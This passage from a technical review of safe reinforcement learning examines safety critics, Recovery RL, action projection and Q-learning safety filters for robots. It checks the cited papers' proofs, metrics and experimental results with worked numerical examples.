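They also prove a bound on how much the safety constraint slows learning, which gets worse as the budget shrinks. If the budget shrinks at a matching rate during training, they show that the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training would roughly double the failures. But this second bound also grows with the number of possible states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles.

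### Five simulated tasks

The experiments use five simulated environments with episodes of 500 steps. In two, a point or a car crosses a maze with traps and fails after spending 25 steps in the traps. In two others, a robot arm has to push an upright block to a goal without toppling it, or push a block without letting it leave a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot, Laikago, has to walk as fast as it can without falling. Apart from the reward, the only feedback the agent gets is whether it has failed.

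The main baseline is trust region policy optimization, which keeps its policy updates small and has no safety constraint. A second version has a 10-point penalty for each failure. The other baselines are constrained policy optimization and an adaptation of Eysenbach's 2017 method that measures uncertainty by how much its 20 safety critics disagree.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with rewards similar to or better than all the baselines. Constrained policy optimization and the 20-critic method also ended with almost no failures, but the conservative agent reached that level much earlier. These results are averages over four runs, and the paper shows failures and returns only as curves, so there are no exact counts to compare. The paper also gives the budget for the main comparison as 0.03 in one place and 0.05 in another.

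The baselines also don't show how much the extra term contributes, because the conservative agent differs from them in its critic, its action test and its policy updates. The paper has no run of the same algorithm with α set to 0, and this omission matters more because the results don't clearly differ between α = 0.05 and α = 5. The paper also doesn't compare against SQRL, since the two methods appeared at about the same time.

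In a separate test, stricter budgets led to fewer failures and slower learning in every environment. Quite a few failures still occurred with a budget of 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theory can't account for precisely. Since ε is never positive at this budget, the robot presumably used the fallback nearly all the time, and the action that looked safest to an untrained critic was often unsafe. An agent that learns about failure only by failing can't avoid this stage. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen budget.

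The car failed far less often when its buffer started with 1,000 previously recorded steps, each marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. The baselines also improved, but by less.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also say that their approach will fail, without further assumptions, on tasks where staying stable is difficult. For every method they tested, they had to start the Laikago robot with a controller that could already keep it standing. If a robot falls whatever it does, every action in its data looks dangerous, and raising the risk estimates further doesn't help it find a safe one. They suggest starting with tasks where safety is easier to achieve, which is close to what SQRL does in pre-training.

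### When high estimates go flat

The extra term may also make the critic less informative. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue that conservative critics give high estimates to large regions, which makes dangerous places hard to distinguish from merely unfamiliar ones. Their Uncertain Safety Critic raises estimates mainly where it is uncertain and already predicts a high cost.

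Their critics estimate total future cost instead of a probability of failure, so the budget χ is now a limit on total cost per episode. In the driving tasks, each contact with a hazard adds 0.2 to the cost and doesn't end the episode, so a budget of 5 allows 25 contacts.

The uncertainty score u measures how much of the critic's training data bears on the same parameters as a given action. The exact formula uses the gradients of the network, but for a critic that stores one number per action, it reduces to roughly 1/n, where n is how often the action occurs in the current batch. The method then gives the extra term a separate weight for each recorded action:

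weight = log(1 + u), if the predicted cost is at or below the batch average

weight = 2 · log(1 + u), if it is above the average

In the simple case, an action that occurs 99 times in the batch and has a low predicted cost gets a weight of about 0.01, while one that occurs once and has a high predicted cost gets about 1.39. The conservative push is therefore almost 140 times stronger for the second action.

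The upward push applies to alternative actions sampled uniformly from the whole range of commands, including ones the policy never proposes. Minimising the formula printed in the 2026 conference version of *Safe But Not Sorry* would lower the estimates for these actions, but the text describes raising them, so the formula's sign is probably a misprint.

A second step, called refinement, deals with overestimates that would otherwise persist for lack of data. After each update, the learner picks the most uncertain actions in the batch and moves their estimates towards an average of the costs of nearby examples, giving closer examples more weight. If one neighbour has a cost of 0.2 and another, three times as far away, has a cost of 0, the new target is 0.15. This works if cost changes smoothly between neighbours, but a narrow hazard between two safe examples would get a target that is too low.

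Bethell and colleagues compared three critics with the true costs in CarGoal2, where a simulated car has to reach a goal among 20 hazards. Lower numbers are better:

| Error measure | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and hazardous regions | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness of hazard boundaries | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

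The gradient error measures how far the slopes of the estimated costs differ from the true slopes, for instance in how steeply the cost rises as the car nears a hazard. The conservative critic's error was more than three times the plain critic's, although it varied widely (± 1.37). This is the most direct evidence that conservative training distorts the estimates, but it comes from a single environment.

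The slopes matter because these agents learn with a Lagrangian penalty. Training shifts the policy's commands in the direction that raises estimated reward and lowers estimated cost. Adding 0.3 to every cost estimate wouldn't change that direction. It wouldn't change the penalty weight either, because the algorithm adjusts the weight according to the costs the agent has actually incurred. But if the critic gives the same high estimate everywhere within a metre of a hazard, the estimate gives no information there about which way to steer.

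These errors have almost the opposite effect on a hard mask. Adding 0.3 to every estimate would block every action at an ε of 0.1, whereas a flat, high region around a hazard does no harm as long as its edge is in the right place. For a mask, the contrast between safe and hazardous regions may therefore matter more than the slopes. The conservative critic did best by that measure. *Safety Modulation* (2025) distinguishes SQRL and conservative critics, which use their estimates directly to avoid risky exploration, from its own critic, which only helps decide how much weight to give to rewards.

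The agents of Bethell and colleagues also have a filter. If the predicted cost of a proposed action exceeds a tolerance, the agent adds noise to create variations of the action and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. But Bethell and colleagues don't report results without the filter, so its effect can't be separated from the penalty's.

### Reward, cost and unfinished tasks

The summary of *Safe But Not Sorry* claims about 40 per cent fewer safety violations with competitive or higher rewards. In the detailed results, the reduction of "nearly 40%" is for CarButton1, where the car has to press the right button among hazards and wrong buttons. CarButton2 is the same task with more hazards. These are the averages over training, with a cost budget of 5 in both tasks:

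| Agent | CarButton1 reward | CarButton1 cost | CarButton2 reward | CarButton2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Penalty with feedback control | 2.49 | 4.50 | 1.30 | 3.40 |
| Plain critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.02 | 7.69 | 6.32 |

The reduction in CarButton1, from 9.50 to 6.02, is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism. The Uncertain Safety Critic had a higher cost than the conservative critic in CarButton1 and a higher cost than the plain critic in CarButton2. The feedback-controlled penalty had the lowest cost in both tasks but earned little reward. The Uncertain Safety Critic earned the highest rewards and exceeded the budget in both tasks.

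The table also gives little evidence that a conservative critic makes an agent too timid. In CarButton2, the agent with the conservative critic earned more than twice as much reward as the one with the plain critic, but it also incurred a higher cost. Its average cost was also higher in a reaching task for a robot arm (3.91 against 3.18) and in a running task with a speed limit (2.71 against 0.32), although results varied widely between runs. If the conservative critic's cost estimates were too uniform to guide the policy, the agent may have followed the reward instead, and overestimating cost would have made it less careful.

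Bethell and colleagues also ran each trained agent ten times in each task:

| Agent | CarButton1 success | CarButton1 cost | CarButton2 success | CarButton2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| Penalty with feedback control | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Plain critic | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

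The agent with the plain critic touched no hazards in CarButton2, but it never pressed the right button. Its reward, which grows as the car approaches the button, was 0.11, so it probably hardly moved. The agent with the Uncertain Safety Critic succeeded every time, but its cost was about three times the budget in both tasks. These costs are very rough, because there were only ten runs and the CarButton1 cost of 15.9 had a spread of 28.4.

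Refinement seems to account for part of the benefit. Without it, the average training cost in CarButton2 rose from 6.32 to 8.02, while the reward hardly changed. The full method took about 20 hours to train on each CarButton task, compared with 12 for the other agents.

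## Recovery RL: handing control to a second policy

Conservative training changes which actions the critic rejects, but not what the agent does after a rejection. SQRL and the conservative agent both draw more samples from the same policy, which has learned to seek reward. If that policy hardly ever proposes a safe action, the search fails even with perfect risk estimates. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead hands control to a second policy trained only to lower the estimated risk.

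### Two policies and one critic

The task policy learns to maximise reward, with no safety term in its objective. The recovery policy ignores reward and learns to choose actions with a low estimated risk. The safety critic follows the same recursion as SQRL's. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes one action, and the critic estimates its risk.
2. If the estimate is at most ε, the agent executes the proposal.
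3. If the estimate exceeds ε, the agent executes an action from the recovery policy.
4. The learner updates both policies and the critic.

Recovery RL is a form of action replacement in which a learned policy supplies the replacement. The task policy still proposes an action at every step, and it regains control as soon as the safety critic accepts one. It may then steer the agent straight back towards the danger. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2023) describes a problem that arises when the two policies disagree.

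The critic estimates the risk of the two policies acting together. In the earlier braking example, the car is 30 metres from the pedestrian and can stop in 25, but a recovery policy that brakes only three quarters as hard needs 33. A critic based on the best possible braking would still estimate no risk. A correct critic for this pair of policies assigns a high risk, so the recovery policy has to take over earlier. If the recovery policy learns to brake harder, the risk estimates fall and the task policy may drive closer to the pedestrian.

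The estimates also depend on the task policy, as in the slippery rock example, where one visit was riskier for an agent that kept going back. *RECREG* (2026) avoids this dependence by letting the task policy act wherever the backup policy alone could keep the risk within bounds, so changing the task policy doesn't change where it can act.

Thananjeyan and colleagues pre-train the critic and the recovery policy on recorded transitions, some of which show failures. For the navigation tasks, they collected these transitions by repeatedly steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. The critic and the recovery policy both keep learning during the task, whereas SQRL's fine-tuning pseudocode does not update the critic.

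Recovery RL tested the pre-training and the later updates on object extraction, where a simulated arm has to lift a red block without toppling any of the blocks around it. Leaving out the pre-training hurt performance much more than stopping the later updates. The agent still performed well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000. Only 363 of the 20,000 showed a failure, so a representative sample of 1,000 would contain about 18.

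### Switching instead of searching

A second policy helps most when the task policy has become nearly deterministic. Suppose the only safe action is to brake hard, and the task policy gives hard braking a probability of 0.1 per cent. A hundred samples from the task policy will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A recovery policy that has learned to brake hard proposes it immediately, whatever probability the task policy gives it.

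Switching to a recovery policy can also reduce progress more than masking does. On the wet floor with ε at 0.10, the robot averaged 7.5 centimetres of progress with the mask. If a recovery policy instead replaces every rejected proposal with standing still, the action with the lowest estimated risk, average progress drops to 3 centimetres.

The algorithm does not check the recovery action against ε. The recovery policy also favors actions with low risk estimates, so it tends to choose actions whose risk the critic underestimates, as SQRL's fallback does. To counter this, Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the safety critic and use the higher estimate.

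### Relabelling the rejected action

The robot makes little progress as long as the task policy keeps proposing actions that the critic rejects, so the task policy has to learn to propose others. Suppose it proposes a long step, the critic rejects it, and the recovery policy makes the robot stand still. The obvious record, "stand still, 0 centimetres", is accurate but gives the task policy no information about long steps. If the task policy still estimates a reward of 30 centimetres for a long step, it will propose one again, and the robot will again stand still.

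Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store "long step, 0 centimetres" for the task policy, and they call this relabelling. The estimated reward for the long step then drops, so the short step, which gains 10 centimetres, becomes the better choice. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the object-extraction task.

The safety critic, by contrast, must learn from the executed actions. If it were trained on a long step that was proposed but replaced, paired with the outcome "no fall", it would learn that long steps are harmless, and its risk estimate for them would drop until the agent took one. The algorithm therefore keeps two buffers, one with the proposed actions and one with the executed actions. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which reimplements Recovery RL for simulated driving, also stresses the importance of storing both.

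Relabelled records can become outdated. The record "long step, 0 centimetres" is correct only while the critic rejects long steps. If the critic later permits them, the old records still discourage the task policy from taking them. This makes an overestimate of risk harder to undo, because correcting the critic does not correct the old records.

Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the task policy faces a changing environment. In their brief theoretical argument, they assume that the environment stops changing after pre-training, but in the experiments the critic and the recovery policy keep learning.

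### Many proposals, one executed action

The task policy can learn from relabelled transitions that a rejected action led to low reward, but not in which direction to change the action. If the recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, a step slightly too long and one far too long have the same result when both are rejected.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing and analyse it for projection, which executes the permitted action nearest to the one proposed. Suppose a robot has a forward and a sideways command, and forward commands above 0.2 are unsafe. Projection turns both (0.3, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) into (0.2, 0.5). The outcomes are identical, so the policy can't learn from them that 0.3 is closer to being safe than 0.9. It can still learn which sideways command is better, because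 projection leaves the sideways command unchanged. A fixed recovery action replaces both commands, so the policy loses that information too.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to build projection into learning. One treats it as part of the environment, as Recovery RL does with its recovery policy, so the reward critic learns the value of each proposal. An exact critic gives all the aliased proposals the same value, so the policy has no slope to follow between 0.9 and 0.3. A neural network critic is never exact, and its errors may give enough slope for learning to continue.

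The designer can also treat projection as the last layer of the policy. The reward critic then learns only about executed commands, and the learner uses the chain rule to multiply the critic's gradient by the derivative of the executed command with respect to the proposal. Changing the forward proposal from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the executed command at 0.2, so that derivative is zero and the learning signal is zero too, even if the critic is accurate.

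Both designs have the same best achievable return, and for some algorithms with random policies even their updates are identical. The difference matters for deterministic policies. Markgraf and colleagues tested one such algorithm, TD3, on four tasks with seven training runs each. They also tried remedies for aliasing. The returns below are averages, and values closer to zero are better:

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, best penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, best remedy |
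|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without any remedy, projection in the environment did clearly better than projection in the policy on three of the four tasks. When each used its best remedy, projection in the policy did better on three. The comparison somewhat favours projection in the policy, because the last column shows the best of eight settings and the penalty column shows the best of four. Training with projection in the policy also took between 3.5 and 12.5 times as long.

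The penalty subtracts a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed commands from the reward. A forward proposal of 0.9 then lowers the reward by 0.49w and one of 0.3 lowers it by 0.01w, so the policy can again learn which way to change its proposals. When projection is part of the policy, the learner can add the same distance directly to the policy's loss. That pushes proposals only as far as the edge of the permitted set, where the distance becomes zero. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a separate critic that predicts future penalties, which can also move the policy into the interior.

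Penalties can greatly improve results or make them worse. With a second algorithm, A2C, a moderate penalty on the pendulum task cut the average number of interventions from 170 to less than 1 and improved the return from −177 to −25. In the navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles, the strongest penalty increased interventions from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19 to −56. TD3 rarely triggered the projection on the pendulum, so a penalty had little to correct, and the strongest one lowered the return to −45.

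Recovery RL has no such distance penalty, and adding one would not work well. It would pull the task policy towards the recovery policy's action, which could be standing still, instead of towards the nearest permitted action.

### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. In three, a point moves in two dimensions and has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The fourth is a maze in which the agent sees only camera images. In the fifth, a robot arm has to extract an object, and the sixth adds a second, moving arm that the robot must not touch.

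The experiments also included a real robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical system. Using images from an overhead camera, it had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles. Each method had three runs on the robot.

In simulation, the baselines were plain SAC and five safe learning methods. Four of the five, including SQRL, used the same type of safety critic as Recovery RL, pre-trained on the same data, so a better initial critic can't explain Recovery RL's results.

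The comparison with SQRL is still not entirely even. This version of SQRL combines the adjustable penalty with a search for a permitted sample, but omits the original's practice task and masked training episodes. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tuned γ_safe and ε for Recovery RL and used the same values for the other methods, although a threshold that works well for handing over control may not work well for a mask. Only Recovery RL could use the recorded failures to train a recovery policy as well as a critic.

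Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by dividing its successes so far by its failures so far, after adding 1 to each count. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. In the first version of the paper, they claimed 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on a different robot task, in which the instrument had to stay out of an invisible zone.

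### What the ratio hides

An agent with 299 successes and 2 failures scores 300/3, or 100. An agent with 99 successes and no failures also scores 100, although it completed only about a third as many tasks. An agent that never moves scores 1, twice the score of an agent with 199 successes and 399 failures.

When failures are rare, a few of them change the score a lot. With 299 successes, the score is 300 for no failures, 150 for one and 100 for two. Averaging over runs adds to the problem because a single run can raise the average sharply. If nine runs score 10 and a tenth happens to have no failures and scores 300, the average is 39. A twentyfold advantage may therefore come from a large difference in safety or from a difference of a few failures in a few runs.

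Separate counts of successes and failures would settle this, but the paper shows SQRL's only as curves, without printed values. According to the text, the earlier methods generally completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but failed much more often. In object extraction, Recovery RL with a model-based recovery policy had the most successes and the fewest failures. With the moving arm, another method succeeded more often. On the surgical robot, the reported baselines are plain SAC and a Lagrangian penalty, so the factor of 3 does not compare Recovery RL with SQRL.

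### When risk spreads over the whole space

Recovery RL must detect danger early enough for the recovery policy to act. A higher safety discount makes the critic give more weight to later violations, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a value spread the estimated risk over the whole space in the navigation tasks, which made safe and unsafe states difficult to tell apart.

The arithmetic is simple for a policy that sooner or later hits a wall from wherever it starts, as an untrained one might in a narrow maze. The correct estimate is γ_safe to the power of the number of steps left:

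| γ_safe | 1 step from the wall | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted risk one step from the wall and 20 steps away differs by only 0.17, and an ordinary estimation error can hide that difference. Any threshold below 0.8 would reject proposals in both states and leave the recovery policy in control almost everywhere. The correct estimates would be lower if the task policy were trained well enough to avoid the wall from 20 steps away, but it can't reach that point if it never has control.

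Thananjeyan and colleagues used discounts between 0.5 and 0.85, with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. By the look-ahead formula, the critic detects a certain failure between two and eight steps ahead with these settings, and only two steps ahead in the maze. The recovery policy may then have no time to prevent the failure, even if the critic is accurate.

### Failures during recovery

For each task, Thananjeyan and colleagues report what share of failures happened while the recovery policy was in control. They tested two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based kind uses a learned model to predict the results of many action sequences and picks the sequence with the lowest total estimated risk.

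| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Object extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object extraction, moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

Failures were rare or absent in the other two navigation tasks. In most tasks in the table, the critic flagged the danger before the failures, but the recovery policy didn't prevent them. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the early warnings encouraging, because they could be used to call a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn.

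The shares don't show whether the alarms came in time or how selective they were. As Thananjeyan and colleagues note, the table counts a failure against the recovery policy even if the critic detected the danger too late to avoid it. A critic that rejected every proposal would also score 100 per cent, because the recovery policy would always be in control. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the recovery policy was in control without a failure, which the paper doesn't report.

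On the surgical robot, by contrast, all the recorded failures happened while the task policy was in control. The critic had failed to detect the danger, so a human supervisor would not have been alerted. This is the only test on real hardware in the table, and it suggests that detecting danger may be harder than recovering from it when a critic has to estimate risk from images.

Model-free recovery did much worse than model-based recovery in the two extraction tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. Suppose the critic wrongly gives one action a low risk estimate of 0.05, but the action leads to states with estimates of 0.40 and 0.60. Another action has an estimate of 0.12, followed by 0.08 and 0.05. A model-free policy picks the first action. A planner sums the estimates over all three steps and picks the second, because its total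 is 0.25 rather than 1.05. This works only if the critic's errors differ from state to state and the model predicts the next few states well.

The recorded data may be another reason why rescues failed. Transitions that drive an agent into obstacles give the critic examples of failure but few of escape, so its estimates for evasive actions are largely extrapolated until the agent has tried them. Shithil and Liu instead trained their recovery policy on human demonstrations. Operators steered the robot from near-failures back to safety, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times on the real arm. All the critics in their comparison used the same recovery policy, so their results don't show how much the demonstrations helped.

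If the recovery policy can't be improved, the task policy can learn to stay in states where the recovery policy works. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tests this by restarting the recovery policy from every recorded state in which it had to take over. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy, survived 91.3 per cent of these takeovers. With the same recovery policy but without the mechanism that steers the task policy towards recoverable states, it survived 70.4 per cent. Two other robots, whose recovery policies were reliable, survived nearly every time with or without the mechanism. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap on Ant could be partly chance.

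*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model to predict whether, after the task policy's next command, the backup policy could return the system within N steps to a region where it can remain safe. The paper's theorem adds up the risks allowed at each step, so a total risk of 0.1 over 100 steps allows an average of 0.001 per step. The theorem assumes that the system starts inside that region and that the backup policy can keep it there.

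## A safety filter on a soft robot limb: setting the threshold when learned values are off

In SQRL and Recovery RL, the designer has to choose a threshold whose meaning depends on the discount. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this choice in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*. Their critic learns a value that should be positive wherever the agent can still stay safe and negative wherever failure is inevitable, so the ideal threshold is 0. When they ran the filter on a soft silicone limb, however, they had to raise the threshold to 90.

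A high value here means safe, the reverse of a safety critic's scale. Raising the cut-off, which Sue and colleagues write as ε₂, therefore makes the filter stricter, whereas raising ε makes a mask more lenient.

### A penalty that grows with time

The safety reward for a step taken at time t from state x is

r = l(x), if the next state is not a failure

r = −1 / (γ^t · (1 − γ)), if the next state is a failure

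Here t counts the steps since the start of the episode and γ is the discount. The function l(x) lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the distance from danger. For example, it can be the distance to the nearest unsafe state divided by the largest possible distance.

A fixed penalty would be simpler, but the discount shrinks it. Suppose γ is 0.9, every safe step earns the full reward of 1, and the agent starts in an irrecoverable state. The table compares a fixed penalty of 10 with the growing one:

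| Safe steps before failure | Discounted rewards | Value, fixed penalty | Growing penalty at failure | Value, growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | −1.8 | 16.9 | −5.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | +3.0 | 28.7 | −3.5 |
| 20 | 8.8 | +7.6 | 82.3 | −1.2 |

With the fixed penalty, a state ten steps from certain failure looks safe. The growing penalty exactly cancels the discount, so a failure always lowers the discounted return from the start of the episode by 10, and the rewards before it can never add up to 10.

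The values are still close to 0 if the failure happens late. After 50 safe steps, the value in the last column would be −0.05, and a small error in the network could change its sign. The penalty also grows with time, reaching about 376,000 for a failure at step 100, while no safe state is worth more than 10. Sue and colleagues limit the length of training episodes to keep the penalty bounded.

The filter executes the task policy's proposed action if the critic's value for it is above ε₂. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest value, whereas Recovery RL trains a separate policy to choose the replacement. The critic's exact values don't depend on the task policy because they are defined for the safest possible continuation. Sue and colleagues can therefore train the critic and the task policy side by side and later attach the filter to a different policy.

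### Repairing the proof

Their theorem says that, with exact values and a cut-off of 0, the filter never takes the agent out of the set of safe states. The proof supposes the opposite, that in some safe state x the filter executes an action u leading to an irrecoverable or failed state x′. The value of that action is

Q(x, u) = r + γ · V(x′)

where V(x′) is the value of the best action in x′. According to the proof, both terms are negative, so Q(x, u) is negative too. The filter rejects proposals with negative values, so u must be the replacement, which has the highest value of all. Every action in x would then have a negative value, which is impossible in a safe state.

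But r can be positive. In the earlier braking example, the car that holds its speed too long can no longer stop, but it hasn't hit anything yet, so the reward for that step is l(x), which is positive. A positive reward plus a negative future value could have either sign.

Summing the rewards up to the failure closes the gap. Suppose the agent takes action u at time t, N steps earn the rewards l₀ to l_(N−1), and the next step ends in failure. Then

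Q(x, u) = l₀ + γ · l₁ + … + γ^(N−1) · l_(N−1) − γ^N / (γ^(t+N) · (1 − γ))

The factor γ^N cancels, leaving a penalty of 1 / (γ^t · (1 − γ)), which is at least 1 / (1 − γ). The rewards sum to at most (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ), which is less than the penalty. Q(x, u) is therefore negative, and the rest of the proof holds.

The repair works only if the failure comes before the training episode ends. If the agent can delay an inevitable failure past the last step, no penalty enters the sum and the irrecoverable state gets a positive value. The episode limit therefore brings back a bound on how long an inevitable failure can take. Thomas and colleagues assume such a bound, and Sue and colleagues present not needing it as an advantage of their method.

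The theorem also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, a cut-off of 0 corresponds to a risk level that changes with the time step. With γ at 0.9, suppose an action fails at once with probability p and otherwise leads to a future of full rewards, worth 10. Its value is 10 · (1 − p) minus p times the penalty. At the start of the episode, the filter would accept the action for any p below 50 per cent. This limit falls to about 11 per cent at step 20 and 0.003 per cent at step 100.

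### A point and a car in simulation

The simplest test system is a double integrator, a point on a line that can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in either direction. It must stay within 2 metres of the centre and below 3 metres per second. At 1.8 metres from the centre it has 0.2 metres left, so it can stop in time only if it is moving outwards at less than about 0.9 metres per second.

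With ε₂ at 0, the region the critic marked as safe lay entirely inside the true safe region, which is known from the equations of motion, so the critic was stricter than necessary. Raising ε₂ to 90 shrank the marked region further. The goal was inside the permitted zone, and the task policy was already safe without the filter.

The second system, a Dubins car, drives at a constant 1.2 metres per second and can only steer. The direct route to its goal crosses a forbidden circle with a radius of 1 metre. Sue and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and measured the share of episodes, out of 100, that ran to full length without a violation:

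| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large penalty in the reward | −2.1 | 100% |
| Safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods without violations. It earned only 15 per cent as much as the task policy alone, but that policy almost always broke the rules, so a safe car could not match its return.

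Sue and colleagues found the filter's cut-off for this test, 67.38, by trying many values. Episodes were safer with higher cut-offs, but the car earned less reward. They also attached the filter to four policies that had not trained alongside it, including one that steered at random. Three had no violations, and the fourth, trained with a common algorithm called PPO, was safe in 98.8 per cent of episodes.

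### The soft limb

The real limb is a silicone finger with four metal coils inside. An electric current heats a coil, which contracts and bends the limb. The controller can switch the heating on and off, but the coils cool passively, so the limb responds with a delay.

Sue and colleagues trained the filter in a simulator they had fitted to recordings of random movements. The simulator's predictions were typically off by about 15 degrees, and the filter was supposed to keep the limb within 30 degrees of vertical. The task was a fixed 33-second sequence of commands meant to trace a diamond.

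With ε₂ at 90, the limb stayed inside the limit in all the recorded paths. Sue and colleagues say the limb needed this value because of the mismatch between the simulator and the real limb, and they call the resulting filter very conservative. The paper does not report a failure rate or how much of the diamond the limb completed.

A cut-off of 90 no longer separates recoverable states from irrecoverable ones. Exact values can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. At that discount, the filter would accept a proposal only if the limb could afterwards keep a discounted average of at least 90 per cent of the greatest possible distance from the limit. The replacement action also steers the limb as far from the limit as possible, because l(x) rewards distance. On a task that requires working near the limit, the limb would repeatedly lose progress. Sue and colleagues warn that strong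 conflicts between task and safety can cause deadlocks.

Besides the simulator, the critic's inputs are probably a source of error. They were two bending angles and their rates of change, and did not include the temperature of the coils. A limb with hot coils may keep bending while one with cool coils stops, even when both have the same four readings.

The critic's inputs also leave out the time step, on which the penalty depends, so the critic learns something like an average penalty. In the example with γ at 0.9, suppose half the failures through a certain action come at step 0 and half at step 20, so the average penalty is about 46. Discounted over 20 steps, that penalty is 5.6, which is less than the 8.8 points of reward collected on the way, so the irrecoverable state gets a positive value again.

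### What tuning can establish

Raising the cut-off helps if the critic's errors have a known limit. If no learned value is more than 20 away from the true one, a cut-off of 20 rejects every dangerous proposal, because a learned value above 20 implies a true value above 0. The tests on the limb show whether it left the permitted region, but not how large the critic's errors can be.

The filter picks the replacement action with the highest learned value, whatever the cut-off. If learned values are off by up to 20, that action's true value can be up to 40 below that of the best action available. A stricter cut-off only makes the filter step in earlier, when the limb can still tolerate a poor correction.

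Tuning the threshold can't correct a wrong ranking either, as in the example of the bridge and the detour. If a dangerous movement has the highest learned value, any threshold that blocks it also blocks the harmless ones. The filter then executes the dangerous movement anyway, because the replacement is the movement with the highest value.

Tuning the threshold also requires tests. Testing a threshold that is too low on the real limb lets the limb exceed its limit, while the errors that the tuning should correct may not appear in a simulator.

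Even a thousand independent episodes without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The Dubins car's thousand episodes came from only ten training runs, so they may not be independent, and they are weaker evidence if they were also used to choose the cut-off. The result also applies only to the task policy tested. With PPO, the same car failed in about 12 of 1,000 episodes, which Sue and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the policies choose their actions.

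*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses conformal prediction to adjust the safe region. This statistical method measures how wrong a model's past predictions were and sets a margin that would have covered most of the errors. The margin is reliable only if new situations resemble the recorded ones.

### A binary critic

The critic of Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, also avoids a chosen risk level, but it drops the discount altogether. An action has the value 1 if failure can no longer be avoided after it, and 0 otherwise:

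b(s, a) = 1, if I(s) = 1

b(s, a) = min over a′ of b(s′, a′), if I(s) = 0

Without a discount, this recursion has more than one solution. Suppose a robot can stand still forever, and standing still is the best action in its current state. That action leads back to the same state, so the recursion only requires b = b, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. With a discount of 0.9, it would require b = 0.9 · b, which only 0 satisfies.

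Marking every action as unsafe is therefore a valid but useless solution. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution describes a set of states in which the agent can remain safe forever. The set contains no irrecoverable states, and it can omit a safe state only if the agent could never reach the set from that state. For example, if a robot could stay safe on either of two islands but could not cross between them, a solution might mark one whole island as unsafe.

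To keep the network from learning the useless solution, Castellano and colleagues give it examples they know to be safe. The network's output lies between 0 and 1, and they round it at a fixed cut-off of 1/2. After each round of training, they recompute the labels and train again until the network's predictions match all the labels.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, using states near the upright position as the safe examples. They compared the binary critic with one that uses a discount of 0.9999 and learns from the distance to the unsafe region. Over five runs, the binary critic had clearly fewer failures during training and was safe in almost every episode after training. The other critic was fully safe only at its strictest thresholds, which allowed a much narrower range of actions.

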